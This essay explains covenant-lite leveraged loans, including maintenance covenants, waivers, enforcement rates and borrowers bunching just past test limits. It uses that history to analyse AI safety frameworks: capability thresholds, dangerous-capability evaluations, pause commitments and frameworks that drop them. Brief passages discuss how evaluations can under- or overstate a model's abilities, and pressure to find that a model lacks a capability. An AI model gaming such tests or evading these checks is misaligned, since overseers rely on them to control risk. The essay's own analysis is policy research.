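# Covenant-lite lending and AI safety frameworks: what the loss of early-warning tests in loans predicts

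## Loan covenants and AI safety frameworks: the terms explained

A covenant-lite loan lets a heavily indebted company borrow without having to pass a regular test of its finances. Lenders in this market used to require such a test, usually every quarter. They learned from it that a borrower was weakening while the borrower could still pay, and a failed test gave them the right to step in. By the third quarter of 2021, covenant-lite loans made up more than 86% of the market, as Bräuning, Ivashina and Ozdagli report in *High-Yield Debt Covenants and Their Real Effects* (2023).

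An AI safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests its models for abilities that could lead to a catastrophe, and how it limits the danger if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

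Several of these frameworks resemble the old loan contracts in design. The developer sets a threshold in advance, measures against it, and must take some action if the measurement crosses it. Some developers have since loosened their terms. Lenders loosened theirs earlier, so the consequences have had time to appear. Whether that history is a useful guide to AI depends on how closely each part of a framework matches its counterpart in a loan contract.

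### Leveraged loans and their holders

A leveraged loan is a loan to a company that already carries a lot of debt, usually shared among many lenders. *Private Credit and Leveraged Loan Markets* (Banegas, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) puts the American market at about $1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. Of that year's new loans, 52% refinanced older debt or served general purposes, and 38% paid for acquisitions and buyouts. In a buyout, an investment firm (the "sponsor") buys a company largely with borrowed money. Leveraged loans typically run for five years and have a floating interest rate, set about four percentage points above a benchmark. Nearly two-thirds of the outstanding amount has a single-B credit rating, well below investment grade.

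Banks arrange these loans by agreeing terms with the borrower and committing to supply the money, then sell much of each loan in pieces to investors. Most of what they sell is the term loan, a fixed sum that the company borrows for a set number of years. Banks also provide the revolver, a credit line that the company can draw on and repay as it likes.

The largest buyers are collateralized loan obligations, or CLOs. A CLO buys a pool of loans and pays for it by selling bonds in slices. Interest from the pool goes to the safest slice first. Holders of the riskiest slice, the CLO's equity, receive whatever remains and take the first losses. CLOs held 67.2% of the market in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's data for *Private Credit and Leveraged Loan Markets* (2026). Loan mutual funds and exchange-traded funds held 10.6%, and banks, insurers, pension funds and hedge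 funds held the other 22.2%. Some small investors own CLO equity through retail funds. Such funds were cutting their dividends in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Riskiest CLO Funds Are Flashing a Warning Sign* (2026).

So a single borrower has many lenders. In 2019, loans of $500 million or more started with an average of 68 institutional lenders, according to industry data that Bräuning and colleagues cite.

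The private credit market is about the same size, but there one fund or a small group makes the loan and holds it. *Financial Covenants in Private Credit Transactions* (2026), a guide by the law firm Sidley, reports that the vast majority of these deals still include regular financial tests. *Covenant-Lite Loans Overview*, by the law firm Paul Weiss, instead describes covenant-lite terms as commonplace in direct lending too. The two firms may have different deals in mind, since Sidley also finds looser terms spreading among the larger private borrowers.

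### Maintenance covenants: a worked example

A covenant is a promise in a loan contract that limits the borrower or obliges it to meet a test. A maintenance covenant is a financial test that the borrower must pass on regular dates, whatever it does. An incurrence covenant applies only when the borrower takes a listed action, such as borrowing more, paying a dividend or buying another company. A company can therefore breach a maintenance covenant by having a bad year, but it breaches an incurrence covenant only by doing something the contract forbids at the time. Davydenko, Elkamhi and Salerno (2020) observe in *When Are Financial Covenants Relevant?* that managers control dividends and investments far better than they control the company's financial health.

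Suppose a company owes $500 million and earns $100 million a year before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA). Lenders use EBITDA as a rough gauge of the money available to service debt. This company's debt is 5 times its EBITDA, which is well above the median of 3.2 for leveraged loans made in 2025 but equal to the median of 5.0 in private credit, according to Banegas and colleagues.

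Suppose the contract contains a maintenance covenant that allows debt of up to 6.5 times EBITDA. If the debt stays at $500 million, the company reaches the limit when

EBITDA = $500 million ÷ 6.5 ≈ $76.9 million.

If a borrower's debt is 5 times its earnings and the covenant permits 6.5 times, earnings can fall by about 23% before a breach, provided the debt does not change. Lenders call this margin headroom. It equals one minus the current ratio divided by the permitted ratio: 1 − 5/6.5 ≈ 0.23.

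In private credit, lenders typically set the limit so that earnings can fall 25% to 35% below the borrower's or its sponsor's projections before the company breaches it, according to Sidley. If the company in the example had projected flat earnings, that cushion would put its limit between about 6.7 and 7.7 times, so a limit of 6.5 is on the strict side. A company with too small a cushion has to keep asking its lenders for amendments over ordinary fluctuations, while one with too large a cushion can run out of cash before it fails a test, so its lenders lose their chance to act early.

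Suppose the company then loses a large customer. Its earnings over the previous twelve months fall to $90 million, then $80 million, then $75 million, and the ratio rises to 5.6, then 6.25, then 6.7. The company passes the first two tests and fails the third. Its lenders learn of the failure from a compliance certificate, which reports the ratio and usually arrives 45 to 60 days after the quarter ends.

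The company is now in technical default, which means it has broken the contract without missing a payment. The lenders may demand the whole $500 million immediately, but in most cases the two sides renegotiate. The lenders may grant a waiver, which excuses the breach, often in return for a fee, a higher interest rate or tighter terms.

All this happens while the company can still pay. At 8% a year, interest on the loan would be $40 million, and earnings of $75 million would cover it almost twice.

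Contracts commonly let borrowers adjust the EBITDA used in the test by adding back items such as one-off costs and savings that a reorganisation has yet to deliver. If the company may count $5 million of expected savings, its EBITDA rises from $75 million to $80 million, its ratio drops to 6.25 and it passes. Lenders often cap such additions for this reason. Many contracts with sponsors also contain an equity cure, which lets the owner put in new money that counts as earnings for the test. Here $2 million would be enough, since $500 million divided by $77 million is just under 6.5. The business would be no healthier, but the owner would have shown a willingness to put in cash.

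### The same company with a covenant-lite loan

A covenant-lite loan has incurrence covenants but no maintenance covenant for its main lenders. If the same decline happens under this kind of loan, earnings fall to $75 million and the ratio passes 6.5, but the lenders cannot compel the company to negotiate because there was no test for it to fail. They gain no rights until the company misses a payment or breaks some other term.

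That day may come much later. At the same 8% rate, earnings would cover the interest until they fell below $40 million, 60% less than at the start. Debt would then be 12.5 times earnings. Taxes, repairs and principal repayments would bring the day closer, while spare cash and an undrawn credit line would delay it. Before then, the company may also attempt a liability management exercise, a deal in which a distressed borrower uses loose contract terms to raise money or cut debt, often favouring some lenders over others. If the company eventually defaults, the recovery rate is the share of the debt that lenders get back.

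When falling earnings push a borrower past the limit in an incurrence covenant, lenders gain no new rights, but the borrower can lose some freedom. Bräuning and colleagues compare two identical companies, each with a debt limit of 5 times EBITDA. A sharp fall in earnings puts the company with the maintenance covenant into technical default. The company with the incurrence covenant stays in compliance, provided that it takes none of the actions its contract restricts above that level. In a sample of 277 loans, mostly from contracts that the researchers read by hand, incurrence limits on debt averaged 3.6 times EBITDA, against 4.4 for maintenance limits, so the restrictions tended to start first. Once they did, the borrower's rate of investment dropped by 1.83 percentage points, compared with 1 point after a breach of a maintenance covenant.

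This is good evidence that covenant-lite contracts still constrain borrowers, but it comes from companies that file public accounts, and the researchers suspect that such filings miss many buyouts. A restriction on dividends also doesn't force a borrower and its lenders to negotiate. A company that is losing customers can exceed the limit without needing its lenders' consent if it has no plans to borrow, make acquisitions or pay dividends.

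The words "for its main lenders" also matter, because many covenant-lite deals keep a maintenance covenant for the banks that provide the revolving credit line, or revolver. In the usual form, as Sidley describes it, the test applies only when the company has drawn more than an agreed share of the revolver, typically 40% or higher. With a $100 million revolver and a 40% threshold, a company that has drawn $35 million faces no test. Some contracts also let the borrower avoid a test after the quarter has closed by paying down the revolver before the compliance certificate is due. The term loan's holders can act on a breach of this covenant only if the revolver's lenders have already demanded repayment.

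### How a safety framework works

Most AI safety frameworks are built on if-then commitments: if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain protections in place or delay the model. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through one case in detail. Its author, Holden Karnofsky, helped develop the idea in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy.

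The case starts with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards. Karnofsky's threshold is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a biological one. This corresponds to the 6.5 in the loan contract.

The evaluation tests whether a model has reached the threshold. The resemblance to a loan is weaker here, because dividing one number by another can't give the answer. The decisive experiment would give determined novices a laboratory and the model, ask them to make a weapon, and compare them with a group that had only search engines and textbooks, but no one can run it. Developers can instead give people laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with harmless materials, which is slow and expensive. Or they can ask the model questions about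 biology and chemistry, which is quick and was the usual practice when Karnofsky wrote.

A model that does badly on quick tests is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well may or may not have crossed it. Scores can also be too low, if testers fail to draw out what a model can do with better prompts or tools, or too high, if the model memorised similar problems in training. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, expected easy tests to stop reassuring anyone as models improved. He proposed that developers describe in advance the hardest test they could practically run, which he calls a limit eval, and treat a model that passes it as having probably crossed the threshold.

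If the model has reached the threshold, the developer must put safeguards in place. In the weapons case, the first set keeps users from getting the dangerous advice. The developer trains the model to refuse, monitors requests, and hires people to try to get past these defenses. The second set protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft, since anyone who has them can undo the training to refuse.

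The last term is the pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release if the required safeguards are not in place. In Karnofsky's version, a developer that cannot put them in place should not deploy or even store the model, which probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

A careful developer will act before a model reaches the threshold, when evaluations suggest that it is getting close. Karnofsky calls this margin a buffer. It is easy to confuse with headroom, which is how far the borrower's earnings can fall before it fails the covenant test, in this case from $100 million to $77 million. The buffer lies between failing the test and the harm itself. In the loan, it is the range from $77 million down to roughly $40 million, the level at which interest goes unpaid. Covenant-lite lending removed the test that warned lenders when earnings fell into that range.

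### Frameworks with and without a tripwire

A tripwire is a capability threshold that is set in advance and tested on a schedule. If a model crosses it, the developer must take a named action. Karnofsky uses the word more loosely, for the dangerous capability itself, but his conditions for a good tripwire explain why a developer would want few of them. The capability must have a plausible route to real harm. The potential damage must be very high, with at least a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The protections must be hard to build, since a developer can adopt easy ones right away. The capability must also be described precisely enough to guide the design of a test, and it must be one that might arrive fairly soon.

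OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has tripwires in the strict sense. It sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), and OpenAI commits to measuring these capabilities as part of each covered release. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. One Critical level is reached when AI produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months, which is about as close to a financial ratio as anything in this field.

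A framework without a tripwire may keep its thresholds but drop the obligation to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of July 2026, is one example. Its threshold for automated research is at least as exact as OpenAI's, and one way to meet it is for models to replace all of Anthropic's research staff at no more than five times the cost. But crossing a threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to halt. The company commits to keep its existing protections, publish reports on the risks of its models, and pursue a list of public goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". It presents the more demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry and declines to follow them unconditionally on its own. This is a competitor clause, a term that lets a developer lower its safeguards, or makes them conditional, because of what rivals do. Anthropic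 also states that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, which puts it in the position of a lender with a debt limit of 6.5 times EBITDA but no agreed definition of EBITDA.

Williams and Freund read the earlier versions as implying a pause, though with an escape clause. They also stress that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. The comparison with covenant-lite lending holds here too. Removing the quarterly test does not immediately make a borrower a worse company, but it changes what happens later if things go wrong.

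Frameworks without thresholds or stopping conditions existed before 2026. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the testing organisation METR, surveys the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. The framework of Cohere, a Canadian developer, had none of the three. METR counted Anthropic's older version, so the figures predate the change described above.

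### The missing lender

A borrower makes its promises to particular lenders in a contract they can enforce. It calculates its own ratio, but if it breaks a promise, the lenders decide what happens next and what to charge for a waiver. An AI developer addresses its framework to the public, and Anthropic calls its own policy voluntary. At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. All twelve companies in METR's survey provide for updating their frameworks, so the nearest thing to a waiver is an amendment, which the developer can make itself without paying a fee.

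The law has begun to fill part of this gap. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, which gives the state some power over a company that ignores its own policy. The developer still defines the thresholds, and Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its voluntary policy. Unlike a lender, the state has no money at stake and no loan to call in.

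| Part | Leveraged loan | AI safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promise | Borrower | Developer |
| Measure | Debt divided by EBITDA | Evaluations of dangerous capabilities |
| Limit | Maintenance covenant (6.5 times in the example) | Capability threshold |
| Timing | Every quarter | Usually before release and at stages of training |
| Crossing the limit | Breach, or technical default | Threshold crossed |
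| What can follow | Demand for repayment, new terms or a waiver | Stronger safeguards or a pause |
| Form without the early warning | Covenant-lite loan | Framework without a tripwire |
| Who can call in the promise | Lenders | — |

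## What lenders did when a maintenance covenant was breached

After a breach, lenders usually reviewed the borrower's credit more closely and then decided what to ask for in return for a waiver, according to *Losing Control?* (Griffin, Nini and Smith, 2023). They rarely demanded repayment or seized the collateral. The right to demand repayment was useful mainly as a threat, because a company that can't raise $500 million at short notice will accept terms it would have refused before the breach.

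### From breach to waiver

When a loan has several lenders, the bank that arranged it, called the lead arranger, deals with the borrower on behalf of the rest. Bird, Ertan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Lender Forbearance* that the lead arranger has considerable discretion. It may fail to notice a breach, or notice it and not tell the other lenders. If it does tell them, the lenders vote on whether to demand repayment, and the lead arranger typically holds between a quarter and a half of the loan.

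Two of the cases that Bird and colleagues collected show how much the price of a waiver could vary. Enservco, a small oilfield services company, had promised that its earnings would be at least 1.10 times its fixed charges. At the end of September 2017 the ratio was 0.62. Its bank could demand immediate repayment of $23.5 million, so Enservco had to reclassify the debt as a current liability and warn investors that it might not survive if the bank did so. In November the bank waived the breach, let the company skip its next two monthly tests and charged $20,000, less than 0.1% of the debt.

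Yuma Energy, an oil and gas producer, conceded far more after it broke its limit on debt to EBITDA in the third quarter of 2015. Its lenders excused the breach but cut the amount it could borrow from $35 million to $29.8 million and scheduled a further cut to $20 million for the following May. They also required a weekly cash forecast and a monthly list of unpaid bills, and made Yuma cover their legal costs.

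Waiver fees averaged 32 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in Bird and colleagues' data, which would be $1.6 million for the company with the $500 million loan. Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, found that interest margins were also higher on loans taken out after a breach, by 73 basis points in one group of borrowers and 46 in another. Some of that increase presumably reflects weaker borrowers rather than a penalty for the breach.

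Lenders and borrowers often renegotiated loans even when no covenant had been breached. *Renegotiation of financial contracts* (Roberts and Sufi, 2009) followed 1,000 credit agreements signed by American public companies between 1996 and 2005. Of those meant to last more than a year, over 90% had their amount, interest rate or maturity renegotiated early. The average loan was for $450 million, and the average renegotiation raised or lowered the amount by $193 million. Fewer than 18% of renegotiations had any connection with a covenant violation or a missed payment. A later study by Roberts, *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting*, found that the typical bank loan was renegotiated five times, or once every nine months.

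Many of these talks favored the borrower. Companies that had grown, paid down debt or found cheaper loans elsewhere were more likely to get a larger loan or a lower rate. A breach instead gave lenders the stronger position, at a time the borrower had not chosen.

### Investment on either side of the threshold

The effect of a breach on a company is hard to measure because companies that breach are already doing badly. In Chava and Roberts's sample, borrowers with a covenant on the current ratio (short-term assets divided by short-term liabilities) invested an average of 8.6% of the value of their plant and equipment per quarter in the two years before a first breach and 5.1% in the year after. Some of that fall would have happened under any loan contract.

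Chava and Roberts separated the two effects by comparing companies just above and just below a covenant's threshold. Suppose a covenant requires net worth of at least $1 billion. A company with $1.05 billion and one with $0.95 billion should have much the same prospects, but only the second company's lenders have the right to intervene. If investment otherwise changes gradually with net worth, a sudden drop at exactly $1 billion must come from the lenders' new rights. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It needs a precise threshold, so Chava and Roberts used covenants on net worth and the current ratio, which have standard accounting definitions, rather than debt-to-EBITDA covenants, in which the definition of debt can vary from contract to contract.

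Quarterly investment fell by about one percentage point of capital after a breach, or 13% of its earlier level. The estimated drop was still between 0.7 and 1 point when the sample was limited to observations within 20% of the threshold, which excluded more than 60% of the data. Controls for debt, financial health and signs of manipulated accounts made little difference.

Investment fell by 2.3 points at companies with a single lender, but by only 0.3 at those that had borrowed from a large group. It fell by 1.7 points at companies that were new to their lender and by 0.2 at long-standing customers. The test therefore had the largest effect where one lender could act alone or didn't yet know the borrower well. A large leveraged loan, held by dozens of institutions, is closer to the large-group case. Chava and Roberts's loans were also much smaller, with a median of $20 million to $25 million,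 so it is risky to apply their average result to the loans that later became covenant-lite.

### Spending, managers and later performance

Chava and Roberts decline to say whether lower investment is good or bad for a company, since lenders might be stopping wasteful projects or depriving good ones of money. The lenders they interviewed admitted to "advising" managers to spend less after a breach, and to steering them away from growth and towards projects with reliable short-term income. Chart House, a restaurant company, put off remodelling its restaurants in 2003 while it waited for further talks with its lenders.

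Lenders could also write such limits into the contract. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009), in *Creditor control rights and firm investment policy*, found that 32% of the credit agreements they examined explicitly restricted capital spending, and that lenders were more likely to impose a restriction as the borrower's credit worsened. Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Control Rights and Capital Structure*, also found a sharp and lasting drop in new debt after violations, as lenders raised rates and made less credit available.

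The best evidence that lender intervention helped comes from Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*. They searched the filings of American nonfinancial public companies from 1996 to 2008 and found that between 10% and 20% reported a violation each year. Afterwards these companies made fewer acquisitions, invested less, reduced their debt and paid less to shareholders. More of them replaced their chief executive, and the 2009 draft of the paper also records more restructurings and hiring of turnaround specialists. Operating results and share prices then improved.

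A company that breaches a covenant is usually at a low point, so some improvement was likely anyway. But *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms* (Ersahin, Irani and Le, 2021), which used census data on individual workplaces, found that closures and cuts to staff and investment came mainly in peripheral lines of business and at less productive sites. The effect was concentrated in companies whose key lenders had experience of the industry. A shortage of cash alone is hard to reconcile with this pattern, which suggests that the lenders' knowledge helped as well as their power.

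### How often lenders enforced

All these effects depend on lenders choosing to act. Bird and colleagues estimated how often they did so, using 5,171 loan packages from 1996 to 2008. They used each borrower's accounts to calculate whether it was past a covenant limit, then checked whether it had disclosed a material violation. The chance of a disclosure jumped by about 11 percentage points just past the limit, and they conclude from this that lenders enforced about 11% of breaches. The rate stayed below 25% even for severe breaches.

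Enforcement depended on the lenders' circumstances as well as the borrower's. The average enforcement rate varied between 5% and 18% over the period and was highest when credit was tight. It was 5.5 percentage points higher when an unusually large share of loan officers reported tightening their standards. Groups of lenders that needed more members to approve enforcement were 4 points less likely to enforce. Borrowers with access to the bond market were 9 points less likely to face enforcement, presumably because they could borrow elsewhere. A lender that had recently overlooked a breach was about 20 points less likely to punish the next one.

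If AI developers behave the same way, a pause commitment will be weakest during a boom, when money is plentiful and they lose the most by delaying.

The 11% figure is less certain than the broader pattern. The estimate leaves out items that a contract lets the borrower add back to EBITDA, so some of the "breaches" may never have occurred. Griffin and colleagues cite a warning from Dyreng, Ferracuti and others (2022) that such errors may explain the low rate. Bird and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated the estimate on loans whose covenants all have standard definitions, which gave 13.4%. That is a reasonable answer, although those loans make up less than 5% of the sample. Their estimates also fall to around 4% or 5% in some of the narrower comparisons, so the exact number depends a good deal on the method. Davydenko and colleagues, by contrast, cite evidence that more than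 75% of technical violations lead to renegotiation. The figures probably differ so much because the 11% is based on breaches inferred from the accounts, while the 75% is based on violations that the parties themselves recognised.

Lenders to a very indebted company might not act on a breach because they could lose more by forcing it into bankruptcy. Suppose the company's assets are worth $520 million, it owes $500 million, and bankruptcy would destroy 20% of the assets' value. If the lenders demand repayment and force it into bankruptcy, they get $416 million. If they waive the breach, the owners keep a stake that has some value because the business may recover. If that stake is worth $60 million, the loan is worth the remaining $460 million, so the lenders are better off waiving the breach. Davydenko and colleagues build their model on this comparison and argue that a maintenance covenant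 may be worthless to the lenders of such a company, since they would never use it.

Their argument works best for lenders who cannot easily bargain. A single bank could do as Yuma's lenders did and use the same threat to get a higher rate or some early repayment without bankrupting the borrower. The model also assumes that the company's investment is fixed, which rules out the effect that Chava and Roberts measured.

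### Borrowers just on the passing side

Because a breach has painful consequences, borrowers have a reason to influence the test result. Dichev and Skinner (2002) compared borrowers' accounting ratios with their covenant limits and found unusually few borrowers just failing and unusually many just passing. They concluded that managers were adjusting the numbers, or the business itself, to avoid a breach.

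The company with the limit of 6.5 times EBITDA needs earnings of $76.9 million to pass. If it is heading for $76.5 million, it can make up the $400,000 shortfall by booking a sale early, which makes the ratio a less accurate measure of its finances, or by putting off repairs, which slightly harms the business. Either way it passes, and the lenders get no warning when earnings would otherwise have fallen just short. Staff at an AI developer can face similar pressure, as Anthropic's did, to find that a model lacks a capability.

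Bird and colleagues found the same bunching in their own data, and it was about as strong when lenders were likely to enforce the covenant as when they were likely to be lenient. Perhaps borrowers could not tell in advance which kind of lender they had, or wanted to avoid disclosing a breach however the lender would respond. Gentler enforcement might therefore do little to make borrowers report their numbers more honestly.

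Bunching can also distort comparisons at the threshold. If companies pass by cutting investment, those that just passed no longer show what happens without a breach, and the true effect of lenders' intervention would be larger than the measured one. Bird and colleagues found no bunching for covenants on net worth or the current ratio, the two that Chava and Roberts used. That is reassuring about Chava and Roberts's study, but it is hard to reconcile with Dichev and Skinner's findings on the same kinds of covenant.

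### False alarms and better tests

Dichev and Skinner also concluded that a breach did not usually signal serious trouble, because lenders set covenants so tightly and borrowers broke them so often. About a third of the borrowers Chava and Roberts studied broke a covenant at some point.

Griffin and colleagues call financial covenants "tripwires" and treat them like medical tests. A false positive is a breach by a healthy borrower, and a false negative is a distressed borrower that passes. To count both, they read the filings on each new violation by the American public companies in their sample from 1997 to 2019. They classed a company as distressed if its lenders raised the interest rate, cut the loan, required repayment or forced it to sell assets or raise capital. A breach counted as a false positive if the lenders only granted a waiver. A company that went bankrupt within a year without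 a breach counted as a false negative. More than half of all violations were false positives.

Their averages for two periods imply the following for every 1,000 companies in a year.

| | 1997–2003 | 2012–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed companies | 54 | 18 |
| Distressed, with a breach | 39 | 9 |
| Distressed, without a breach | 15 | 9 |
| Healthy, with a breach | 50 | 5 |
| Share of breaches that signalled distress | 44% | about 65% |

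In the earlier period, a company that breached a covenant was more likely to be healthy than distressed. In the later period, it was more likely to be distressed, but the tests also missed half of the distressed companies, up from a little over a quarter.

A looser limit would produce both changes by itself, since it reduces false alarms and increases misses. To find out whether the tests had also improved, Griffin and colleagues assume that lenders and borrowers choose the limit that makes this sum as small as possible:

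expected cost = (share healthy × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm) + (share distressed × miss rate × cost of a miss)

They then estimate how far apart healthy and distressed companies are on the ratio being tested. The gap grew from 2.2 standard deviations to 2.65, so the later covenants were better at separating the two. With the old tests and the new preferences, lenders would have identified only 33% of distressed companies instead of 51.5%. One likely cause of the improvement is that contracts shifted from balance-sheet measures such as net worth towards cash-flow measures such as debt to EBITDA, which respond sooner when a business weakens.

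Preferences changed much more. The expected cost of false alarms relative to misses, implied by the limits the parties chose, rose about tenfold. Roughly a threefold rise came from distress becoming rarer, since a test given mostly to healthy companies will produce mostly false alarms. The rest means that lenders and borrowers had become more willing to miss real distress to avoid a needless negotiation.

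The number of false alarms is uncertain. Griffin and colleagues assume that lenders who granted a free waiver, asking for nothing in return, had found the borrower healthy. But if Bird and colleagues are right, lenders also granted waivers because credit was easy or because they could not agree among themselves. Companies that got a free waiver had less debt and more cash than the others, which supports the assumption on average but does not show that every one of them was healthy. Breaches that had consequences were not always a sign of distress either. Griffin and colleagues cite Chodorow-Reich and Falato (2022), who show that in the 2008 financial crisis, banks that were themselves in trouble used violations to cut credit even to healthy borrowers.

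Among 403 bankruptcies between 1997 and 2020, about half the companies had reported a covenant violation in the preceding year. Creditors of the other half recovered 7 to 11 percentage points less of what they were owed, against an average recovery of 54%. On a debt of $500 million, that is $35 million to $55 million less. The lack of early warning may not explain the whole gap, because a sudden collapse can leave creditors with less and also happen before the company fails a covenant test. The comparison also covers public companies of every kind, and Griffin and colleagues regard the loosening of covenants they describe as separate from the rise of covenant-lite term loans.

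## How maintenance covenants left the leveraged loan market

Covenant-lite loans were a fringe product until the credit boom of the mid-2000s. *Covenant-Light Contracts and Creditor Coordination* (Becker and Ivashina, 2016) reports that they reached 25% of new American leveraged loans in the second quarter of 2007, vanished in 2008 and passed their old peak by the end of 2012. In 2015 they made up 70%. The latest figure, through the third quarter of 2025, is about 90% of large leveraged loans, according to ABF Journal's *The Covenant Divide*, which cites Leveraged Commentary & Data (LCD), the data service that Becker and Ivashina also used. In September 2025 the credit rating agency Moody's called the loans that still had maintenance covenants a "small and shrinking" number, according to InvestmentNews' *Private equity leans on weaker credit safeguards, Moody’s says* (2025).

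These shares don't all measure the same thing. In the first quarter of 2014, covenant-lite loans were 43% of new leveraged loans by number but 54% by value, because larger loans were more likely to lack a test. LCD also classifies each loan separately, whatever else the company has borrowed. Berlin, Nini and Yu, in *Concentration of Control Rights in Leveraged Loan Syndicates* (2019), instead looked at all of a company's loans together, including its bank credit line, and found that about 1% of deals had no maintenance covenant on any loan.

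| Period | Share | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2007 | 25% | New leveraged loans that are covenant-lite | Becker and Ivashina, from LCD |
| Q1 2014 | 43% by number, 54% by value | The same | Becker and Ivashina, from LCD |
| 2015 | 70% | The same | Becker and Ivashina |
| Q3 2021 | More than 86% | The leveraged loan market | Bräuning and colleagues |
| Through Q3 2025 | About 90% | Large leveraged loans | ABF Journal, from LCD |
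| 2005–2014 | About 1% | Deals with no maintenance covenant on any of the company's loans | Berlin and colleagues |

### Why lenders gave up the tests

How well the loan market predicts what AI developers will do depends on why lenders dropped the tests. If they did so because dozens of lenders could not agree on a waiver, the loan market is a poor guide, since AI developers write and amend their frameworks alone. The two cases are more alike if lenders dropped the tests to win business in a boom.

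Becker and Ivashina found that the extra interest on covenant-lite loans fell as such loans spread, though it should have risen if borrowers' demand had driven the change. Defenders of these loans tend to argue that demand did drive it, because companies that had struggled with their lenders in 2008 came out of the crisis willing to pay more for a loan without tests. Between the first and second halves of the period from late 2009 to 2014, the average interest margin on new covenant-lite loans fell from 615 basis points to 445, while the margin on loans with maintenance covenants fell only from 468 to 436. The gap between them therefore shrank from 147 basis points to 9.

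Some of the fall in the covenant-lite premium reflects a change in which companies were borrowing. After adjusting for loan size, loan purpose and the borrower's credit rating, Becker and Ivashina still found a fall of about 50 basis points. Among companies refinancing an older loan, those that switched to covenant-lite terms paid about 70 basis points extra in the first half of the period and nothing extra in the second. Lenders had become more willing to grant looser terms, which borrowers may well have wanted all along.

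Jeremy Stein, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, suggested in 2013 that fund managers might accept weaker rights over borrowers because of how investors judge them. The benchmarks investors use count a fund's yield but not those rights, so when interest rates are low, a manager can look better by giving up some rights for a little more yield. Becker and Ivashina tested whether an overheated market could explain the covenant-lite share. They measured how quickly new loans sold and their price when trading began, along with several general indicators of credit conditions, and found that all had a weak or inconsistent relationship with that share.

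Inflows to CLOs and loan mutual funds tracked the covenant-lite share much better, accounting for about half of its variation over time. A one-standard-deviation increase in CLO inflows went with a rise of 7.8 percentage points in the share. Becker and Ivashina attribute this to the difficulty of coordinating many lenders. A covenant breach helps lenders only if they can then negotiate, and the market had filled with investors badly placed to do so. The number of fund managers buying leveraged loans grew from 74 in 2000 to 307 in 2007, fell by almost half after the crisis and was back at 316 by mid-2014. Each might hold hundreds of positions. In December 2014, for example, a single manager ran Fidelity's High Income Fund, which held 594 securities, mostly low-rated corporate bonds.

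These investors also disagree among themselves. A CLO manager usually earns more when the CLO's equity does well, and so may prefer to delay a restructuring in the hope of a recovery. A mutual fund's investors share gains and losses equally and can withdraw their money. In a sample of 31,836 loans issued between 2001 and 2014, each additional CLO or mutual fund among the lenders was associated with about a 2 percentage point higher chance that a loan was covenant-lite, even among loans issued in the same month. Where CLOs and mutual funds held stakes of similar size, the chance was 25 percentage points higher.

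Becker and Ivashina don't claim that the investors caused the terms of any particular loan, since banks draft the contract before they know who will buy it. Their case against overheating is also weaker than it looks because, as they concede, large inflows into loan funds are part of what an overheated market is. The comparison of loans from the same month is better evidence, because market conditions were the same for all of them, and it supports the coordination explanation.

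That explanation accounts less well for the rest of the contract. Becker and Ivashina found that the mix of investors had little to do with how strictly a loan limited new debt, dividends or the sale of assets. Yet those limits had weakened too. *Weak Credit Covenants* (Ivashina and Vallee, 2020) analysed 1,240 credit agreements and found that nearly all of them restricted these actions but also allowed exceptions. A "carve-out" exempts one kind of action altogether. For example, a ban on new secured debt might not apply to debt with a second claim on the collateral. A "deductible" exempts any action up to a fixed amount, such as the first $100 million of new debt. About half of the companies had debt below 5 times EBITDA when they borrowed, but the exceptions in over 70% of the contracts let the borrower later add secured debt beyond that level.

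Lenders received only modestly higher interest for accepting such terms. After the clothing retailer J. Crew used such exceptions in 2017 to take collateral away from its lenders, loans to other companies with similar contracts lost value and those companies' shares gained. Investors apparently had not fully priced the risk when they bought the loans. The exceptions were most generous in buyouts and where banks kept less of the loan. If their purpose was to avoid difficult negotiations, they should also have been more generous where a company's debts were more complicated, but they were not. Ivashina and Vallee conclude that expert borrowers took advantage of investors who wanted yield.

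Ivashina co-wrote both papers, and they fit together reasonably well. The number of lenders helps explain why the quarterly test disappeared. The appetite for yield, which Becker and Ivashina could not rule out, better explains why the remaining limits became so easy to get around.

### Bank rules and loans that are easy to sell

The banks that arrange leveraged loans had their own reason to drop the tests. After the 2008 crisis, regulators made it harder for banks to keep these loans, so banks had to be able to sell them. Prilmeier and Stulz argue in *The Cov-lite Liquidity Advantage* (August 2026) that this pressure favoured covenant-lite loans because they are easier to sell. The covenant-lite share rose more at banks that faced stricter regulation, at banks that had failed a stress test outright, and at banks with the worst results in the test's most severe scenario.

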